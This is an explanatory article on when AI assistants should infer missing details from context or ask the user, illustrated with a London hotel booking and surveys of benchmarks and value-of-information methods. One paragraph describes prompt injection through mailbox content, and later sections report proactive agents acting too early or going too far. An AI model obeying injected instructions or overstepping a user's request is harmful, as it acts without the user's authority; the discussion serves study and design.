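# When an AI assistant should infer from context and when it should ask the user

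## What can an assistant know that the user did not say?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks described in ordinary language. Early assistants mostly produced text, but current ones also read mail, edit files, fill in forms and spend money. An assistant that chooses its own steps and uses tools to complete a task is called an agent. Ordinary instructions leave a great deal out. A request is underspecified when it omits something the assistant needs to do what the user wants.

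The assistant can fill such a gap from ambient context, which is information available to it that the user did not state in the request, such as files, tool results, past conversations and stored memories. It can also ask the user a clarifying question. Both carry risks. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers choosing between inferring and asking one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents. Constant pauses take away the autonomy that people wanted from an agent, but an agent that never pauses will eventually do something its user did not intend.

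### The London hotel

A user who has connected a calendar, a mailbox and a booking history to an assistant might type, "Book my usual hotel in London for the conference." A secretary who had worked for the user for several years might need nothing more, but the assistant has to settle quite a few things before it pays for a room.

| What is missing | Where it might be | What could still go wrong |
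|---|---|---|
| Which hotel is "usual" | Booking history, confirmation emails | The user switched hotels recently, or means a chain and not a building |
| Which conference | Calendar, registration email | The user has two events in London this season |
| Which nights | Calendar, the organiser's programme | The entry covers the conference days, and the user likes to arrive the evening before |
| How many guests | Past bookings | This time a partner is coming |
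| Price limit | The employer's travel policy | The user is paying for this trip |
| Refundable or prepaid rate | Past bookings, weakly | The choice depends on how sure the user is of going |
| Whether the hotel has a room | The booking site | The hotel is full |

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests of this kind. The agents operate a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and receive a history of 3,051 events from an invented user's life. One request is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can identify the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and party size, which are specific to this occasion and not in the history. The 130 tasks contain an average of 2.87 decisions each that depend on the user. The agent can settle 1.98 of these from the history and has to ask the user about the other 0.89.

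That split is clearer than it would be in real booking histories, because the researchers rewrote weak or mixed evidence for a habit until it pointed one way. They did include ten tasks in which a habit has shifted, such as a traveller who chose window seats for years but only aisle seats in recent months. In those tasks, the agent should follow the recent trend. The same rule is less reliable for hotels, since three recent stays somewhere new may only mean that the usual hotel was full.

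### Why people leave things out

People make such short requests of each other all the time. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described talk as a cooperative effort in which each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose requires. His maxims spell out this expectation. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. In his best-known example, a driver beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but his answer would be irrelevant unless he thought it might be, so he conveys that it may be. Grice called this kind of unspoken meaning an implicature.

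A user who asks for "my usual hotel" similarly implies that one hotel fits the description and that the assistant can find it. The assistant can also infer something from what the user leaves out, because a cooperative speaker who wanted a room for two this time would have mentioned it. That inference is less certain when the user may simply have forgotten. Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel an implicature, for example by adding "but somewhere cheaper", and that a remark's implied meaning is indeterminate when several different assumptions may each make it sensible.

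In Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature from the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. All of this must be available to both parties, and both must know or assume that it is. Assistants often fail to meet this condition. A secretary and an employer have a fair idea of what the other knows, but a user may suppose that an assistant can see a booking made through the company's travel agent when it has no access to that system. An assistant may also find an old email that the user has forgotten it can reach, and act on background that the user doesn't have in mind. Such an inference can be correct and still be an intrusion, a problem addressed by the privacy theory called contextual integrity.

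The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, studied how people maintain this shared background, which they called common ground, meaning mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Speakers aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfect understanding, and they try to minimise the joint work of reaching it. It often takes less work to say something rough and let the other person correct it. In one recorded conversation, a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra?", the listener replies "yeah, Allegra", and the speaker continues the story.

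The effort such a repair takes depends on the medium. Changing speakers takes almost no effort face to face, but in letters and email it is a little like starting the exchange again. Someone who types a request to an agent and then closes the laptop is closer to a letter writer, so a question may go unanswered for hours. In conversation, a listener's reply also usually shows how they understood the remark before anyone acts on it. If the assistant books immediately, the user may first learn how it understood "usual" from a credit card charge.

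### The sources of ambient context

The sources differ in how much an assistant can trust them, how quickly they go out of date, and who can add to them. The table sorts them by whose records they are, because sorting by how an agent reaches them would put nearly all of them under tools.

| Source | In the London case | Reliability | Age | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Earlier messages about the trip | High for what the user states, lower for passing remarks | Minutes or hours | The user, and whoever wrote any text the user pastes in |
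| Stored memory: facts the system keeps about a user for later conversations | "Prefers a quiet room" | Mixed, since a short note loses the occasion behind it | Months or years | The user and the assistant |
| Files and screens | Calendar, mailbox, booking history | Good for past transactions, weaker for plans | Seconds to years | The user, colleagues with shared access, and anyone who can send an email |
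| Sensors | The phone's location and clock | Good for where and when, poor for why | Seconds | Mainly the device |
| Tool results | Rooms and prices on a booking site | Depends on what the tool returns and leaves out | Fresh, but prices move | The site's owner, hotels, reviewers |
| The operator's instructions | A list of approved hotels | Authoritative on limits, with nothing about this trip | Since the last edit | The business that deploys the assistant |

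Reliability also depends on the question. A booking history is excellent evidence of where the user slept in March but poor evidence of how many nights they want in October. Calendars are less dependable than they look. *The calendar as a sensor* (Lovett, O'Neill and colleagues) compared office calendars with what took place and found that the calendar "does not represent reality well", because genuine events are hidden among reminders and similar entries. The paper proposed combining calendar data with location and social-network data. An entry reading "London conf?" could be a firm plan or something the user meant to think about, and a registration receipt in the mailbox would help the assistant tell which.

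One weakness of the mailbox is that strangers can write to it. An email can contain text that looks like an instruction to the assistant, and Anthropic warns that a vulnerable model might obey it. This is called prompt injection when someone with no authority over the assistant hides instructions in content it reads. An operator's instructions, by contrast, do carry authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and assigns each a level of authority in case they conflict. So if the user's employer runs the assistant and has set a price cap, the cap limits what the assistant may book but is no evidence of what the user would like.

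Problems with tool results often come from what they omit. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a request to cancel the flight reservation for "Sophia Silva" when two reservations match the name. One search tool lists both. Another shows one but reports a count of two, and a third returns the first match with no sign of the other. The agent therefore gets different evidence from the same records, depending on the tool. The paper analyses the problem with presupposition theory, the branch of linguistics that deals with what a sentence takes for granted.

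### What an arranged environment shows

A user's surroundings can be evidence of what they want, even if they never meant to communicate it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that by the time a robot starts work in a place where people live, those people have already arranged it to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that someone has been taking care to walk round it.

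Their method runs this reasoning backwards. The robot sees a single state of the room, s₀. It supposes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some number of steps, usually choosing well by her own lights, and that unknown weights θ describe what she values. The probability of finding the room as it is adds up every history τ that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all histories τ that end in s₀

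The robot then looks for the weights that make the observed room most likely, and adds them to the goal it has explicitly received.

Shah and colleagues tried this in small grid worlds. Told only to reach a purple door, a robot that followed the instruction to the letter walked through the vase, and theirs went round it. In another world the robot received no goal at all, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and went on harvesting. A third contained a running toy train and one battery where there had been two; the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and delivered the remaining battery. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Her never having broken it was then no evidence that she cared, and the robot smashed it. (When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more routes and spared the vase.)

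*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. The robot can reasonably conclude from the carpet's condition that people keep off it.

A booking history is a similar trace and has the same limits. Like the faraway vase, a family room in London is something the history can't help with if the user has never brought a child there. The assumed time span also matters. If Alice picked two apples in a hundred steps, she cannot have wanted apples much, and three stays at a hotel in ten years mean less than three since the spring. The experiments also relied on hand-picked features, a known model of how the world changes, and the assumption that one person had done the arranging, which is seldom true of a shared calendar. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated robots and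 did fairly well from a handful of observed states, but concluded that the state of the environment cannot completely replace being told the goal. Inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving things as they are, while users usually request a change. When the two conflict, Shah and colleagues suggest, the robot should perhaps tell Alice and ask.

### Gaps of fact and gaps of preference

An assistant can find some missing facts with a lookup, meaning a read-only step such as a search or opening a file. For example, it can check whether the hotel has a room on Tuesday, which the user probably doesn't know. But searching the booking site can't settle whether the user would rather be near the venue this time, because that is a preference. Anthropic also distinguishes gaps an agent can research for itself from questions of "preference or intent that only the user can settle".

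In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 steps from a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. They found that 89.1% concerned the state of the world and 10.9% concerned the user. The proportion will not hold everywhere, because an airline's agent works from a database of bookings and rules. In iPrefBench, about 31% of the personal decisions need the user's input, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it leaves out plain facts such as availability.

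Li and colleagues also give a way for an agent to tell the two apart. The agent writes down several plausible readings of what the user wants and, for each one, estimates the probabilities of its possible next actions. Its total uncertainty, measured as entropy, then splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between readings + average uncertainty within a reading

If a user has a conference across town and asks for their "usual hotel", they could mean the building near King's Cross or the chain that owns it. The agent would certainly check King's Cross under the first reading and the chain's branch by the venue under the second. All the uncertainty (one bit, if the readings are equally likely) lies between the readings, so the agent should ask. If the hotel is clear but the agent can't tell which of two sets of dates is right because it hasn't opened the calendar, it is equally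 unsure of the dates under either reading. The whole bit then lies within the readings, so the agent should look the dates up.

When both parts are high, their system asks first, because the right lookup may depend on the goal. That order seems wrong for the London request. Before the agent opens the booking history, "usual hotel" has many readings that point to different actions, so the rule would make it ask the user a question that one lookup might answer. The measure shows where the readings disagree, but it does not by itself show whether the user or a lookup can resolve the disagreement.

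Many gaps involve both a fact and a preference. Which hotel the user has usually chosen is a fact, and it is evidence of whether they want that hotel again, which is a preference. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent has to recall a preference that holds only under certain conditions, notice that neither memory nor the request shows whether those conditions hold, and then ask or explore. A user might always take the King's Cross hotel when their employer pays and a cheaper one otherwise. Some lookups may also need the user's permission. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude submits travel receipts, learns that a hotel charge exceeds a nightly cap whose amount it doesn't know, and may pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

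### What the assistant can do about a gap

The assistant has six options, and they differ mainly in how much the user gets to see before the result is final.

- Look it up: open the calendar and read the conference dates.
- Infer and act: book the hotel from the last nine trips and report that the booking is done.
- Act and disclose: book a refundable room, then say which nights it assumed while the user can still cancel. Disclosure in this sense requires an action that someone can undo.
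- Offer alternatives: show the King's Cross hotel and the one by the venue, with prices, and let the user pick.
- Ask: "Do you want to arrive the night before?"
- Hold back: leave the room unbooked, and explain why.

Offering alternatives works well when a lookup returns several candidates. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "return the shirt I bought last week" after buying several; the agent should list the purchases and let the user choose. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, sorts their responses to missing information by what they tell the user. An agent may ask and wait, ask while continuing to work, or proceed and flag its assumptions. It may also give the user no chance to object, either by treating its assumptions as established or by silently dropping the part of the task that depended on the missing fact.

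A single request can call for several of these. For the London booking, the assistant might read the calendar, take the hotel from the booking history, find a refundable room for the conference nights, book it, and tell the user the dates and the cancellation deadline. If only a prepaid rate is left, the assistant can no longer book first and tell the user afterwards. It then has to weigh the bother of asking about the extra night against how much the answer would improve the result, which decision theorists call the value of information.

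## When is a question worth its cost?

A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the assistant does. In 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer set out how to calculate the value of information, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the calculation to language-model agents.

The assistant first gives a probability b(θ) to each thing θ the user might want. In the London example, suppose "my usual hotel" means the one near King's Cross with probability 0.8 and the one by the conference venue with probability 0.2. The assistant also needs a utility U(θ, a), which measures how good action a would be if the user wanted θ. Let booking the right hotel have utility 15 and the wrong one 0, on a scale where asking the user one question subtracts 1.

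If the assistant acts now, the expected utility of each action is its average over what the user might want:

EU(a | b) = Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a), over all θ

Booking King's Cross scores 0.8 × 15 = 12, and booking by the venue scores 3. The value of acting now, V(b), is the higher of the two, 12.

To price a question q, the assistant goes through the answers y that the user might give. Each answer would turn b into a revised belief b_y, under which some action is best. The average over the answers is the value of acting after asking:

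V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) × V(b_y), over all answers y

"Which hotel do you mean?" has two possible answers here, and after either one the assistant books the right room and scores 15. The answer is therefore worth 15 − 12 = 3, which is more than the cost of 1, so the assistant should ask.

With one likely reading, one unlikely reading and an answer that settles the matter, the calculation reduces to a single line. Let p be the chance that the best guess is right, D the gap in value between a right and a wrong result, and c the cost of asking. Acting on the guess loses D with probability 1 − p, and the answer removes that loss. So the assistant should ask if

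(1 − p) × D > c

### The hotel in numbers

| Situation | p | D | Value of the answer | With c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has not opened the booking history | 0.8 | 15 | 3 | Ask |
| The history points clearly to King's Cross | 0.95 | 15 | 0.75 | Act |
| Same history, but the room is non-refundable | 0.95 | 50 | 2.5 | Ask |
| The history is stale, though the assistant still assumes 0.95 | 0.7 | 15 | 4.5 | Should ask, but acts |

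Opening the history requires nothing from the user, and it makes the question unnecessary if the user can cancel the room. If the room is non-refundable, the same evidence isn't enough. In the last row, the user has changed hotels and the history doesn't show it. The assistant calculates that an answer is worth 0.75 and books without asking, but the answer was worth 4.5. The assistant was confident and its arithmetic was correct, but it should have asked.

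D also depends on whether the user catches a mistake in time and what it costs to fix. Suppose cancelling and rebooking costs the user 2. If the user is certain to notice a wrong booking in time, D falls from 15 to 2. The answer is then worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 even before the assistant opens the history, so the assistant can book and say what it assumed. If the user notices only half the time, D averages 8.5, the answer is worth 0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7, and the assistant should ask first.

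In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built such corrections into REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and possibly being corrected. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall. In that comparison, which used a small model, every other method needed more exchanges than REVOIR.

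### Answers that change nothing

For an agent that reasons correctly, free information never lowers expected utility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the standard proof. The agent's revised beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal its present belief. The expected utility of each action is a straight-line function of belief, and the highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so choosing after the answer does at least as well on average as choosing before it. The proof assumes that the same actions are available either way and that asking changes only what the agent knows. It also shows that asking gains nothing when no answer would change the action, as when an assistant would book King's Cross whatever the user replied.

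A fact can matter a good deal to the user and still not be worth a question. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a person holds facts missing from the agent's records. An optimisation program values each fact by the worst-case loss from not knowing it, which avoids having to assign the fact a probability. In one task, a factory is blending candy. Today's glucose-syrup price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. The maltose price does change the blend, so it may be worth asking about.

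The same tasks include pairs of facts that sound alike, only one of which affects the plan. For example, a dispatcher might know that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only vehicle 1's deadline changes the best routes. Current models are only slightly more likely to learn the useful fact than the other one. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the look-alikes. On the largest set of tasks this difference disappeared, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task.

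### Doing nothing, asking and acting

The use of this reasoning in software assistants goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned each email the user opened and could create a calendar appointment from it. A text classifier, first trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead. Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't, so its expected utility is a straight line in p:

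expected utility = p × (utility if wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility if unwanted)

Horvitz drew the lines without numbers, so the scores here are only illustrative. Suppose doing nothing scores 1 when the user wants nothing and 0.2 when they want an appointment. Acting scores 0 and 1 in the same two cases, and asking scores 0.7 and 0.8. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the lines for doing nothing and asking cross at p = 0.33, and those for asking and acting cross at p = 0.78. LookOut would do nothing below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and create the appointment above 0.78.

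The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted window is worse for someone deep in other work, so LookOut should need more confidence before it acts. A rushed user loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act with less confidence. Horvitz let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week, which was less of a burden on the user than a question.

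LookOut had to decide whether the user wanted help. The person booking a hotel has already asked for it, so most of the uncertainty is about which help they want. That makes the calculation harder, because the possible wishes can't be placed on a single scale from "no" to "yes".

### Testing the rule on language models

Dong and colleagues have the model supply everything needed to decide whether to ask a question. At each turn, it drafts a few questions, each with a short list of possible answers, such as yes or no. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts how the user would answer in each case, and then re-estimates the probabilities as though it had heard each answer. The agent uses these estimates to compute the value of every question, then subtracts the cost of asking. If the best question's net value is positive, the agent asks it and repeats the process.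 Otherwise it commits to an action.

The researchers tested this on four tasks. In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, with a reward of 1 for success. A medical version, based on real doctor-patient conversations, had 15 possible diseases and a reward of 10. In the third task, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict the next one from three options. In the fourth, the agent shopped on a simulated website after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request.

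The competing agents never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model was unsure, or asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers tried a range of thresholds and question counts, then compared the value-of-information agent with the best of these rivals. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind today's models, the value-of-information agent matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. The results counted as matches sometimes include slightly lower scores. With GPT-4.1 and a very small penalty for each question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14 on the combined animal and medical task, while an agent allowed up to twenty questions every time scored 14.40.

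A sweep of question costs on that task, with Gemini, shows where the method fails:

| Cost per question | Best tuned rival | Rival's score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

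The result in the bottom row should not occur if the agent's probabilities are accurate, because such an agent asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it does at least as well as one that never asks. Unless the result is noise, the model overestimated the value of its questions, and this error hurt its results once each question carried a large penalty.

### What the simpler rules leave out

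A confidence threshold tells the assistant to ask whenever p is below some fixed level. The value-of-information rule can take the same form, since (1 − p) × D > c is equivalent to

p < 1 − c/D

The right threshold is 0.93 for the refundable room and 0.98 for the non-refundable one. A fixed threshold is therefore correct for only one ratio of cost to stakes, which is why the best setting in the table falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as the cost of asking rises.

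In an example from Dong and colleagues, each question has a cost of 0.05. In the animal game, their value-of-information agent correctly answered "alpaca" after eight questions, at 55% confidence. An agent that waited for 90% confidence would have continued to question 17 and given the same answer. In the medical game, the model reached 90% confidence in a wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome, after nine questions. Because more was at stake, the value-of-information agent kept asking, and by question 13 it had changed the diagnosis to constipation.

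Another approach picks the question with the highest expected information gain. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, who also use a version of it as a training reward, define it as the expected fall in uncertainty about the user's goal, again measured as entropy:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

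This measure doesn't account for the stakes. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the user would like a high or a low floor, but is 95% sure which hotel they want. Asking about the floor gains one bit of information, and asking about the hotel gains about 0.29 bits. But if the user would lose 1 from a wrong floor and 50 from a wrong non-refundable hotel, asking about the floor prevents an expected loss of 0.5 and asking about the hotel prevents one of 2.5. An assistant that maximised information would ask about the floor, even though asking about the hotel is more useful.

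Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the same system with a reward for good answers and with a reward for certainty. With a small Llama model, the version rewarded for good answers reached its best correctness score, 0.55, after an average of 5.6 questions. The version rewarded for certainty asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The saving in questions is a stronger result than the slight gain in correctness. An agent that voted over 20 sampled responses scored higher still (0.56) with about as many questions, but needed far more computation. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

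A model may also be unsure because it lacks knowledge, and asking the user doesn't help if they want that same information from the assistant, such as who won a tournament. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) presents a method called INTENT-SIM, in which the model writes a clarifying question, samples ten answers a user might give, and groups those with the same meaning. For example, if the user asks how many Grammys Whitney Houston "has", most of the simulated answers might refer to awards won and a few to nominations. The entropy across the groups measures how unclear the request is, separately from whether the model knows the answer.

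INTENT-SIM was the best method in four of six combinations of model and task, but its AUROC ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63, on models that are now several generations old. AUROC here is the probability that a request that would benefit from a question ranks above one that would not, so 0.5 is no better than random. INTENT-SIM also does not account for the stakes. The operator sets a budget, such as questions on 20% of requests, and the method picks the least clear requests, regardless of whether a mistake would spoil a translation or lose a deposit. To keep the quality of the questions from affecting the comparison, the researchers supplied questions written with knowledge of the correct interpretations, which an assistant would not have in practice.

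Detecting ambiguity is still difficult. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, count the distinct readings of a request without generating an answer to each. This took less computation than comparing answers, but raised the average AUROC only from about 0.61 to 0.63. They point out that two readings can lead to the same answer, as when the same building is the tallest whether measured to its tip or to its highest occupied floor. Their measure treats such a request as ambiguous, but under the value-of-information rule a question would be pointless unless the difference might matter later in the conversation.

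### When the probabilities are wrong

An error in p changes the computed value of an answer by the size of the error times D. If an assistant puts its chance of being right at 0.99 when it is really 0.95, the error hardly matters for a refundable room. For the non-refundable one, the computed value drops from 2.5 to 0.5, and the assistant books without asking. Overconfidence therefore affects the rule most when a mistake would do the most harm.

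Agents are often overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated confidence is useful for ranking cases by risk, but is too high to use as a probability until it is recalibrated against results. INTENT-SIM needs only the ranking, because a fixed budget determines how many cases it asks about. The value-of-information rule needs a calibrated probability because it multiplies that probability by a loss.

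Training may help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding agents for forecasts that match how their attempts turn out, and finds that even a weak agent's confidence can become a reliable early signal. But that signal covers every kind of failure, including those that no answer from the user will fix, such as a booking site that keeps crashing. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the agent needs the narrower probability that it has misread the request.

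Stale history is especially risky because context seems to discourage models from asking questions, regardless of its quality. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models that received retrieved documents along with a question were less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. An assistant given nine old hotel bookings might also be less likely to ask.

### What real users say back

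The formula assumes that the answer settles the matter. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how to tell a real change in a user's preferences from a planted memory, drops that assumption and gives each answer a fixed chance ε of being wrong. If the assistant simply does what the answer says, it should then ask when

(1 − p − ε) × D > c

If one in twenty of the user's answers is wrong, the value of asking at p = 0.8 and D = 15 falls from 3 to 2.25. At p = 0.95 it falls to zero, because the guess is as reliable as the answer. An assistant can do better by combining the answer with the booking history.

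Most of these experiments used language models to simulate users, and people are less forthcoming. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 participants worked with a planning agent, using notes on the facts it lacked. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. That weakens the case for acting first and relying on corrections, because a user may reject the room the assistant booked without saying which one to book instead.

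The methods described here also evaluate one question at a time, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is short-sighted. Some answers are valuable only in combination. In a ride-planning task from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on journeys made no difference on its own, but it changed the best plan once the agent knew the other missing facts. An agent that scored each question separately at the start would not have asked about the limit.

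### Readings that are not on the list

The probabilities cover only the possibilities the model has identified. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, distinguish the ambiguity in a request from the part of it that a given model can detect. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can recall only one of the films won't detect the ambiguity. Larger models recognised more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set.

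REVOIR uses five possible intentions at a time in its question-answering test. If the right one is missing, the probabilities of the five still add up to 1. Suppose the user's recent stays were booked through the company's travel agent, whose records the assistant can't reach. The assistant finds only a series of bookings at King's Cross, so it sets p close to 1 and the value of asking close to zero.

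One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". Reserving 0.03 adds 0.45 to the value of asking about a refundable room, which isn't enough by itself to justify a question. For a non-refundable room it adds 1.5, which is enough. The size of the reserve is a guess, though past surprises could inform it. The question's wording also matters. A user who wants a third hotel will probably say so if asked "Which hotel should I book?" but may not if asked "King's Cross or the one by the venue?"

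### Who sets the cost, and who bears it

In these experiments, the researchers chose c rather than deriving it from measurements of how much people mind being interrupted. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost and say that measuring the real burden on users is an open problem. In REVOIR's question-answering test, a message has no cost within a word budget, and the cost then rises to 1 at twice the budget. In its cooking tasks, REVOIR sets the cost of a question at 0.0005 because the rival methods took no account of cost.

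The number chosen for a question's cost can determine whether the assistant should ask. In the first row of the hotel table, if a question costs the user 4 instead of 1 because they are about to board a plane, the assistant should book King's Cross instead of asking. Someone also has to choose D, which means deciding how many questions a lost deposit is worth. Even well-chosen numbers soon become wrong, because an answer loses value once the agent has done the work it would have changed.

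Both Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also count only the user's gains and losses. Suppose the room is prepaid with the employer's money, and a wrong booking would mean a loss of 15 for the user and 35 for the employer. With p = 0.95, an assistant that considers only the user calculates an expected loss of 0.75 and books. Counting both losses gives 2.5, so it should ask. The employer's loss is easy to add to D, but someone must still decide how much weight to give it. The user can say which hotel they meant, but the company's travel policy, or someone entitled to speak for the company, must determine whether it accepts the risk of a prepaid room.

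## How much does acting on the user's surroundings help?

The calculations so far assume that the user has made a request. An assistant that can see the user's screen, calendar or code can also notice a need and offer to meet it before the user asks. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) calls an assistant proactive when it anticipates such needs and addresses them without an explicit request. In the London example, the assistant might see a conference registration arrive in the mailbox, find no hotel on the calendar for those nights, and offer to book the usual one.

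The main argument for acting on the user's surroundings is that asking for help takes effort. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, point out that a person who wants help from a chat assistant has to copy over the relevant document or code and then describe the task. If the assistant can already read the file, the user doesn't have to copy anything, and if it also guesses the task correctly, the user doesn't have to describe it.

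An assistant can also meet needs that users would never raise, such as when they don't know that a better feature exists. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) describes a system that analyzes screen recordings of people using spreadsheets. It identifies clumsy routines, such as repeated find-and-replace, and suggests a better way.

### From noticing a need to offering help

A proactive assistant receives a stream of events, such as the user's taps, incoming messages or readings from a wearable device, and uses them to guess what the user is trying to do. It then decides whether to step in and how far to go. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the assistant into two parts. One part watches and can only read, wait or make a proposal, while the other has the tools to change things and starts only when the user accepts. If a roommate texts that the soap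 has run out, the watching part can check the half-finished shopping list and suggest adding soap, but the list doesn't change until the user agrees.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four degrees of help: only observing, drawing the user's attention to something, preparing an action, and carrying it out. Evidence that supports one degree may not support the next. For example, a trip in the calendar and a shortage of supplies can justify a reminder without giving the assistant permission to buy anything.

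Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, give a rule for deciding whether to step in. The assistant estimates p_need, the probability that the user needs help, and p_accept, the probability that the user would accept an offer. An unwanted offer, or false alarm, costs C_FA, and a missed chance to help costs C_FN. The assistant steps in if

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Multiplying out gives a form that is easier to interpret:

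p_accept × p_need × C_FN ≥ (1 − p_accept) × C_FA

The left side is the expected loss from staying silent, and the right side is the expected loss from speaking. Suppose an unwanted offer has a loss of 1 and a missed chance to help has a loss of 3. If the calendar shows a conference registration but no hotel, the assistant might set p_need at 0.9. It should offer a room if the chance of acceptance, p_accept, is at least 0.27. If it finds an email in which a friend offers a spare bed, p_need might fall to 0.2, which raises the threshold to 0.63. The system makes quick estimates first and reasons at length only when p_accept is close to the threshold, because more thought might change the decision there.

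Fu and colleagues trained a small model to follow this rule and tested it on 233 clips from ProactiveBench, a collection of user activity in coding, writing and daily life. About 23% of the model's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier agent published with the benchmark and 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model used to train it. The small model offered help in 99% of the cases where it was wanted. A panel of three language models judged which offers were wanted. Human experts also judged the small model and DeepSeek-R1 and ranked them in the same order, with 26% of offers unwanted for the small model and 30% for DeepSeek-R1.

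The rule accounts for only part of that improvement. Before training, the same small model already had an unwanted-offer rate of 27%, though it missed about a quarter of the cases where help was needed. The threshold also depends on good estimates. When Fu and colleagues applied it to an uncalibrated p_need, 32% of offers were unwanted, compared with 28% for a fixed threshold of 0.5.

### Results on benchmarks

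Current models still step in too readily. Pei and colleagues collected 8,000 responses from ten recent models to 400 invented situations, and 20 trained annotators judged whether each response was acceptable. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73% of the time. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses, or 27% of all responses, came too early or went too far.

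The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded partly because it took no action in 30% of its responses. Qwen 3.8-27B took no action in only 0.4% of its responses. It never failed to help when help was needed, but annotators accepted only 55% of its responses.

Nathani and colleagues tested seven models, now about a year old, on 143 tasks on a simulated phone. Another language model played the user and had to move through the apps screen by screen. The two best assistants completed about 42% of the tasks. The simulated user accepted 78% of the proposals from one of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but that model was unreliable. It completed 61% of the tasks at least once in four attempts and only 18% in all four.

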